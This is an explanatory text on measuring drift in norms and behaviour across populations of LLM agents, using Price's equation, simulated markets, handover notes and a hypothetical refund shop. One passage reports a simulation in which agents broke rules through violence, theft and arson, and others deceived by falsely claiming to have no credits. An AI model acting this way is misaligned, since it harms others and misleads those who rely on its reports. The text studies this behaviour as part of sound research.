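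The experiments are good evidence that interaction can change the positions models state, including political and moral ones. They are much weaker evidence about how models act, because the groups only chose labels, gave opinions or answered questionnaires. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the conference version of Tanaka's paper, adds a choice among municipal budget plans, which is closer to a real decision, but it identifies the plans by neutral codes.

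### Telling bias from chance

To find out why the refund agents came to pay at once, the manager needs to test them alone, let them work together, and repeat the whole shop many times from the same start. Alisch and colleagues' ten runs of one society served a similar purpose, since they showed which pairs of agents became partners more often than chance would predict. As with the shared board, each run counts as one observation. The results might look like this:

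| Fresh agents alone | 20 runs of the whole shop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once in 50% of cases | 11 runs end with paying at once, 9 with checking | Chance decided each run |
| Pay at once in 50% of cases | All 20 end with paying at once | A bias that appears once agents have histories |
| Pay at once in 60% of cases | All 20 end with paying at once | Interaction strengthened the agents' preference |
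| Pay at once in 40% of cases | All 20 end with paying at once | Interaction reversed the agents' preference |

If both outcomes are equally likely, the probability that n runs all end the same way is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 16 for five runs and 1 in 512 for ten, so ten matching runs are strong evidence of bias. Mixed results take more runs to interpret. For example, 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12 per cent of the time.

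Scattered outcomes don't prove that the agents are unbiased, because a slight bias may show only in a larger group. The manager should test the number of agents the shop will use, and test again before expanding from ten agents to a hundred. The runs must also be long enough, because a group that is still divided after a week may not have finished. Flint and colleagues gave their simulated groups up to 1,000 rounds, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) allows up to 100,000.

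When runs consistently shift in the same direction, the cause may be the set-up rather than the agents' view of the question. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separate a model's leaning on the topic from two other influences. These are a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains and a pull towards the position of the agent that speaks first. If the test always asks "Should we pay at once?", or the same agent always opens the discussion, 20 runs could shift in the same direction for that reason. Randomly varying the wording and the first speaker between runs would prevent this. Another control, following Zheng and colleagues, is to have some agents write roughly the same number of claims alone, to measure how much changes without partners.

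The sampling temperature and the network of contacts between agents should also stay the same in every run. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that a higher temperature slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 8B agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) explains that the speed of agreement in a naming game also depends on which agents can meet.

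Once the shop has changed, the manager can copy one agent, with its notebook, and test it without telling it what the others do. If it still pays at once, its own history is enough to sustain the change. If it goes back to half, the change depends on what it sees the others doing. The manager can then clear one, three, five and all ten notebooks, each in a separate copy of the shop, to find out how many must be cleared before the remaining agents no longer lead the cleared ones back to paying at once.

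Even clearing all ten may not fix the problem permanently. If chance decided the outcome, the shop could settle on either treatment next time. If all 20 earlier runs ended with paying at once, the agents will probably return to it, and the manager will have to change something else, such as the instructions, the model or the reward for matching.

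## How is change measured when members are replaced?

Companies retire agents, copy the ones that seem to work well and switch to new model versions. Suppose the refund shop replaces its three slowest agents with copies of its three fastest. The slowest agents took longer because they looked up every parcel, so the shop now does fewer lookups. If the manager tested the seven remaining agents before and after the replacement, none would show any change. To find out why lookups fell, the manager needs a record of which agents left and what replaced them.

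### Splitting the change in an average

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates changes in who belongs to a population from changes in its members. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from a few definitions. Each agent i in the old population has a score zᵢ, such as the share of test claims on which it does the required lookup. Every agent in the new population has one ancestor in the old one. An agent that stayed is its own ancestor, and a copy's ancestor is the agent whose instructions and notebook it received. The fitness wᵢ is the share of the new population descended from agent i, divided by agent i's share of the old population, so fitness averages 1. Δzᵢ is the average score of agent i's descendants minus agent i's own score.

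The new average is then E[w(z + Δz)], where E is the average over the old population. Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives

change in the average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term is the covariance of fitness and score, which Gardner calls selection. It is negative if high-scoring agents leave fewer descendants. The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, is the change in score within lines, weighted by each line's number of descendants.

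Suppose a test scores the ten refund agents from 0 to 1 on caution. Five score 0.8 and five score 0.2, so the average is 0.5. After some months of closing and copying agents, two of the ten descend from those that scored 0.8 and eight from those that scored 0.2. Meanwhile, better morning guidance has raised every line's score by 0.1.

| | Share before | Share after | Fitness | Caution before | Caution after |
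|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious lines | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Less cautious lines | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The new average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The selection term is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2) − 0.5 = −0.18, and the within-line term is +0.10. Together they give the total change of −0.08. The engineer who improved the guidance could truthfully report success because every line became more cautious, but customers would still find the shop less careful on average.

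The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and can't be used on its own to predict next month's change. Gardner recalls critics comparing it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team", but he considers it useful as a definition of selection. It is useful to the manager because it separates two kinds of change that need different repairs. A large selection term is a reason to check how the shop chooses which agents to copy, and a large within-line term is a reason to check notebooks, guidance and model versions.

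The −0.18 is exact for this shop, but it is weak evidence that the shop's way of choosing works against caution. If each of the ten places had gone to a descendant of a randomly chosen agent, a split at least as uneven as two to eight would still occur about 11 per cent of the time. "Selection" here doesn't mean that anybody preferred less cautious agents, or even that caution affected which agents survived. Gardner describes a version of the measure that removes chance by replacing each agent's actual fitness with its expected fitness over all possible outcomes. Estimating expected fitness would take many runs of the shop from the same start.

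Agents without an ancestor don't fit the equation. Rice (2020), in *Universal rules for the interaction of selection and transmission in evolution*, names a closed population as its only simplifying assumption. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, give an extended form that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including migration, with Price's equation as a special case. If newcomers are the only complication, ordinary arithmetic is enough. When a share m of the new population has no ancestor,

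change in the average = (1 − m) × [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] + m × (newcomers' average − old average).

Suppose the shop also buys two agents from another supplier, each with a caution score of 0.9. The average over all twelve is (10 × 0.42 + 2 × 0.9)/12 = 0.5, the same as at the start. Selection contributed −0.15, change within lines +0.083 and the newcomers +0.067. These contributions sum to zero, so a weekly report of the average would show no change.

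What counts as an ancestor isn't always obvious. When the shop moved five agents to a cheaper model that skips lookups, each new agent may have kept its predecessor's notebook. If the manager traces lines by notebook, the whole fall in lookups is change within lines, but if the manager traces them by model, the same fall comes from newcomers. Both calculations are correct, so it's best to choose the rule before seeing the results.

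### Selection among agents that can't learn

Selection needs variation, since removing some of ten identical agents and copying the others can't change the average. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in instructions are enough. Each population had twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the software removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the model rewrite that survivor's instructions "with variation" for a replacement.

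The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and their starting instructions didn't mention money. An agent's tendencies therefore stayed the same for as long as it survived. The researchers ran three conditions, ten times each:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token of output cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free. An agent that used 310 tokens a round lost 210 units each time and went bankrupt after five rounds.
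- In the neutral condition there was no money. The software removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random others.

These are the averages over ten runs, with the first and last rounds for accuracy and tokens:

| | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Founding lines left at the end | Share of the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
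| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although wrong answers carried no penalty there. Working through a problem takes tokens, and token use correlated with accuracy at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so removing the agents that used many tokens also removed the accurate ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track similar side effects in training, which, unlike the market, changes the weights. A shop that copied its cheapest refund agents every month might lose the agents that do lookups in the same way, because lookups also use tokens.

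Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, a control with no market. With ten runs, that rise could be chance (p = 0.12), but it is about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The model may tend to write more elaborate instructions each time it rewrites them, which would be change within lines in the Price equation. The accuracy market therefore probably did not cause the full 57-point rise. Its final accuracy was 27 points above the neutral condition's, but that comparison is rough because the accuracy market replaced fewer agents and so involved less rewriting. In the token market, selection must have outweighed any tendency toward more elaborate instructions.

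In eight of the ten token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from one founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs. Any other unusual feature of that founder's instructions could have spread along with their brevity. Because the agents in a run were so closely related, Pilgrim and colleagues used one value per run in their tests.

The final instructions are easy to read: some from the accuracy market told the agent to double-check its calculations, while one from the token market read "You are a silent calculator". A rule to put care before speed comes close to a value, but the study measured skill at arithmetic. It also used only one model, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. The study is still good evidence that selection can change a population without any agent learning, though how fast this happens in real companies is unknown.

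In practice, users may do the selecting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who each choose a model and a general attitude for their assistant. A user compares results with a random other user and copies that user's choices with a probability that rises with the gap between them, under a standard rule:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)).

With β = 1, as in the simulation, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who is 2 points ahead 88 per cent of the time. The user copies the peer's attitude and model together, so an attitude could spread only because it came with a successful model. Occasional random changes keep the population moving around a typical mix, so a single snapshot could easily be misleading.

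### What a successor loses when it inherits only notes

In the market, each replacement inherited instructions but no experience. A company that retires a refund agent might instead have it write a note for its successor. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what is lost in such notes. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as which settings of two dials make a button work. Agents that knew nothing of the rules nearly always failed, while those given a 300-character statement of them almost always succeeded. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

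All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent had gained from experience. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain played about as well as the single agent had in its fourth game.

The two conditions differ in several ways, so Liu added two more chains. Let M be the single agent's score and R the score of the ordinary chain. F is the score of a chain in which each new agent receives the complete record of earlier games instead of a note. C is the score when the new agent receives a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could consult the complete record. Then

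M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The three parts are the losses from changing the agent, from compressing the record once, and from compressing it repeatedly by writing each note from the previous one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its loss was largest, the scores out of 5 were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, one compression lowered the score by 0.82, and repeated compression lowered it by a further 1.82. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra lost about as much from one compression as from repeated compression. These losses are exaggerated because the games were chosen for having the largest losses. Over all 56 games, giving the writer the full record recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss of 0.64.

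These scores measure knowledge of rules, not values, but the notes suggest which kinds of rule would survive a handover. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also stated it correctly in 89 per cent of cases. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14 per cent. If only these two rates applied, the share of correct facts would settle at about 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56 per cent, wherever it started. In the experiment, it levelled off at 50 per cent. False statements were rare, but the next note repeated 60 per cent of them.

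So agents that pass notes to their successors preserve conclusions fairly well but seldom reach new ones. A refund agent's "approve returning customers quickly" fits in one line and would probably pass to its successor. But agents might never note a pattern of fraud that shows only over hundreds of claims, because no single agent sees enough of them. In Liu's games, asking the writer to record evidence, or to list what was confirmed and still open, made little difference. Writing each note from the original records helped much more.

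Liu found no loss from changing the agent, but the successors ran on the same model as their predecessors, so the result doesn't cover a new model version. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) treats the model that wrote a memory and the model that reads it as separate variables, and tests switches in each direction. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) switches models partway through a series of related tasks, and the new model continues from the old one's history.

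The refund shop could test each model with each set of notes. Suppose the old model does 98 per cent of lookups with its own notes and 97 per cent with the new model's notes. The new model does 97 per cent with its own notes but only 60 per cent with the old model's. The rate drops only when the new model reads the old model's notes, which is what happens on the day of the upgrade. Testing the new model with an empty notebook, or the old model with its own notes, would miss this drop.

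### Populations built from different models

A new model version can also affect the agents around it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared five simulated towns of ten agents each over 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Agents could talk, vote and trade. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited these acts. An agent that ran out of energy died.

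| | Agents alive at the end | Share of actions that broke these rules | Same model in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The mixed town started with three Gemini agents, three Grok agents and two of each other model, and three agents survived. If every agent had broken rules at the same rate as its model did in a single-model town, the average agent would have broken a rule in about 3.1 per cent of its actions. The actual average was about 1.5 per cent, and most of the gap comes from the Grok agents. The mix of models therefore doesn't predict the town's behaviour by itself. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents, and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on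 the population around it.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and published figures from one representative run of each. They say that the broad outcomes were consistent across runs but specific numbers varied, so some of the difference between two towns' rates could come from variation between runs. The all-Grok town also died out within four days, so its rate describes a much shorter and more desperate period than the full 15 days. Agents on the same model also behaved very differently. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town broke rules in 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent of their actions, and two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

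Violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues read as possible saturation or growing restraint. But seven of the ten agents died, and if the worst offenders were among them, the curve would have flattened without any agent becoming more restrained. In the Price equation this is selection, acting only through deaths because no agents were copied. Comparing the same surviving agents before and after the curve levelled off would separate the two explanations.

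The result also depends on what is measured. The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson, but it had the most confirmed cases of deception (18), mostly agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits. A company that replaced its agents with Claude to avoid those crimes might get more deception.

No town in Emergence World gained a member. The mixed town voted to create one and published a welcome letter, but the new agent never appeared. The study therefore compares populations that differed from the start and provides little evidence about what happens when one member replaces another.

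### Does a norm outlive its founders?

The psychologists Jacobs and Campbell studied this question in people in 1961. A small, still light in a dark room seems to move, and they had groups of people say aloud how far it moved. Some members were confederates who gave estimates of 15 to 16 inches, while ordinary groups settled at about 4 inches. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, who passed on what they had learned to later arrivals. The exaggerated estimates fell sharply towards the ordinary level as members changed.

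MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the planted norm had been too extreme and too narrow to last. In the 1970s they repeated the test with groups of four. Three confederates gave estimates centred on either 12 or 18 inches, over a wider range, and one member changed after every 30 rounds of judgements. These are the median estimates once no confederates remained:

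| | First group without confederates | Fourth | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted norm of 12 inches | 11.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Planted norm of 18 inches | 16.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| No planted norm | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

If the longest-serving member always left first, nobody in the fourth group had ever sat with a confederate. The group's estimates were still about twice the ordinary level, so the norm had persisted after its founders left. It was also fading, and the more extreme norm faded faster. There were only two groups per condition, but the design usefully includes a control row, without which one couldn't tell how much of the final 7.5 inches was left over from the planted norm and how much people would have said anyway.

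MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, in which groups of three had to reach a target number without talking. Groups dropped a difficult arbitrary procedure by the fourth generation, but kept an easy, equally arbitrary one for all eleven generations. If language model agents are similar, a habit of skipping lookups might survive more replacements than a habit of doing them.

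*GlossoGen* (2026) tested newcomers with language models, although it studied codes instead of values. Pairs of agents had to treat an imaginary creature while keeping their messages very short, and some invented codes such as "P6 L 12 g". After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one partner with a new agent that had seen the messages from the last 0, 1, 5 or 10 rounds, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more history they had seen, though results varied widely between codes. With one code by GPT-5.4, success rose from 85 per cent of rounds for the original pair to 97 per cent for the new pair. With one by Claude Opus 4.7, it fell from 94 to 55 per cent. Newcomers also asked their partners what symbols meant, so they did not learn only from the messages they had been shown.

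In the refund shop, the manager could start with ten agents that have come to skip lookups. Each week, the manager replaces the longest-serving agent with a fresh one that has the same model and standing instructions but an empty notebook. After ten weeks, all the original agents are gone, and after 19, so is every agent that worked with one of them. The original agents resemble the committed minorities in the naming game, except that they leave. A second shop, which starts with ten fresh agents and a clean board, provides the ordinary lookup rate for comparison.

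The manager then repeats the replacement with the shared board wiped at the start and kept empty. Unlike the crossed test of old and fresh agents with old and clean boards, this one lets newcomers learn from older members through their work together. If the control shop does 98 per cent of its lookups, the results might mean the following:

| Board kept | Board kept empty | Likely location of the norm |
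|---|---|---|
| Lookups stay low | Lookups return to 98% | The board |
| Lookups stay low | Lookups stay low | The members, who pass it on to newcomers |
| Lookups return to 98% | Lookups return to 98% | The founders, who took it with them |
| Lookups return to 98% | Lookups stay low | The members, while the board corrects newcomers |

Deleting only old posts would be a poor substitute for wiping the whole board. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), the agents had no memory of their own, and the text in their shared store gradually decayed. Structure in the store outlasted any piece of text because agents kept reading the text and writing new versions. If a refund agent reposts the 40-dollar rule every few days, deleting everything older than a month won't remove it.

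Each run of the whole shop counts as one observation, as with the shared board. Newcomers should at first use the same model as the agents they replace.

### What to write down before an agent leaves

These calculations need records that are hard to reconstruct later. The first is a membership record of when each agent joined and left, how much of the work it did, and why it left. In the example where the three slowest agents were closed, the reason for closing them explains the fall in lookups better than any test of the remaining agents.

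The second is ancestry. For each new agent, the shop should record which earlier agent supplied its instructions and notebook, or that none did. Some agents will have several ancestors, for instance if the company merges two notebooks, and the equation must be extended to cover them. Without these records, comparing the ten caution scores before and after would show only that the average fell by 0.08.

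The same record should include the model version and an exact copy of the memory each agent inherited. That copy should cover anything the software stores for the agent, such as the list of followed accounts in the society that Alisch and colleagues built.

The shop should also test a frozen copy of each agent when it leaves and of its successor when it arrives, ideally before the provider withdraws the old model. Suppose a retiring agent scores 0.8 on caution, and its successor scores 0.7 on its first day and 0.9 after three months. The line has gained 0.1 overall, as in the earlier example, but it lost 0.1 at the handover and gained 0.2 over the next three months. A shop that replaced its agents every week would see the loss each time and might never see the gain.
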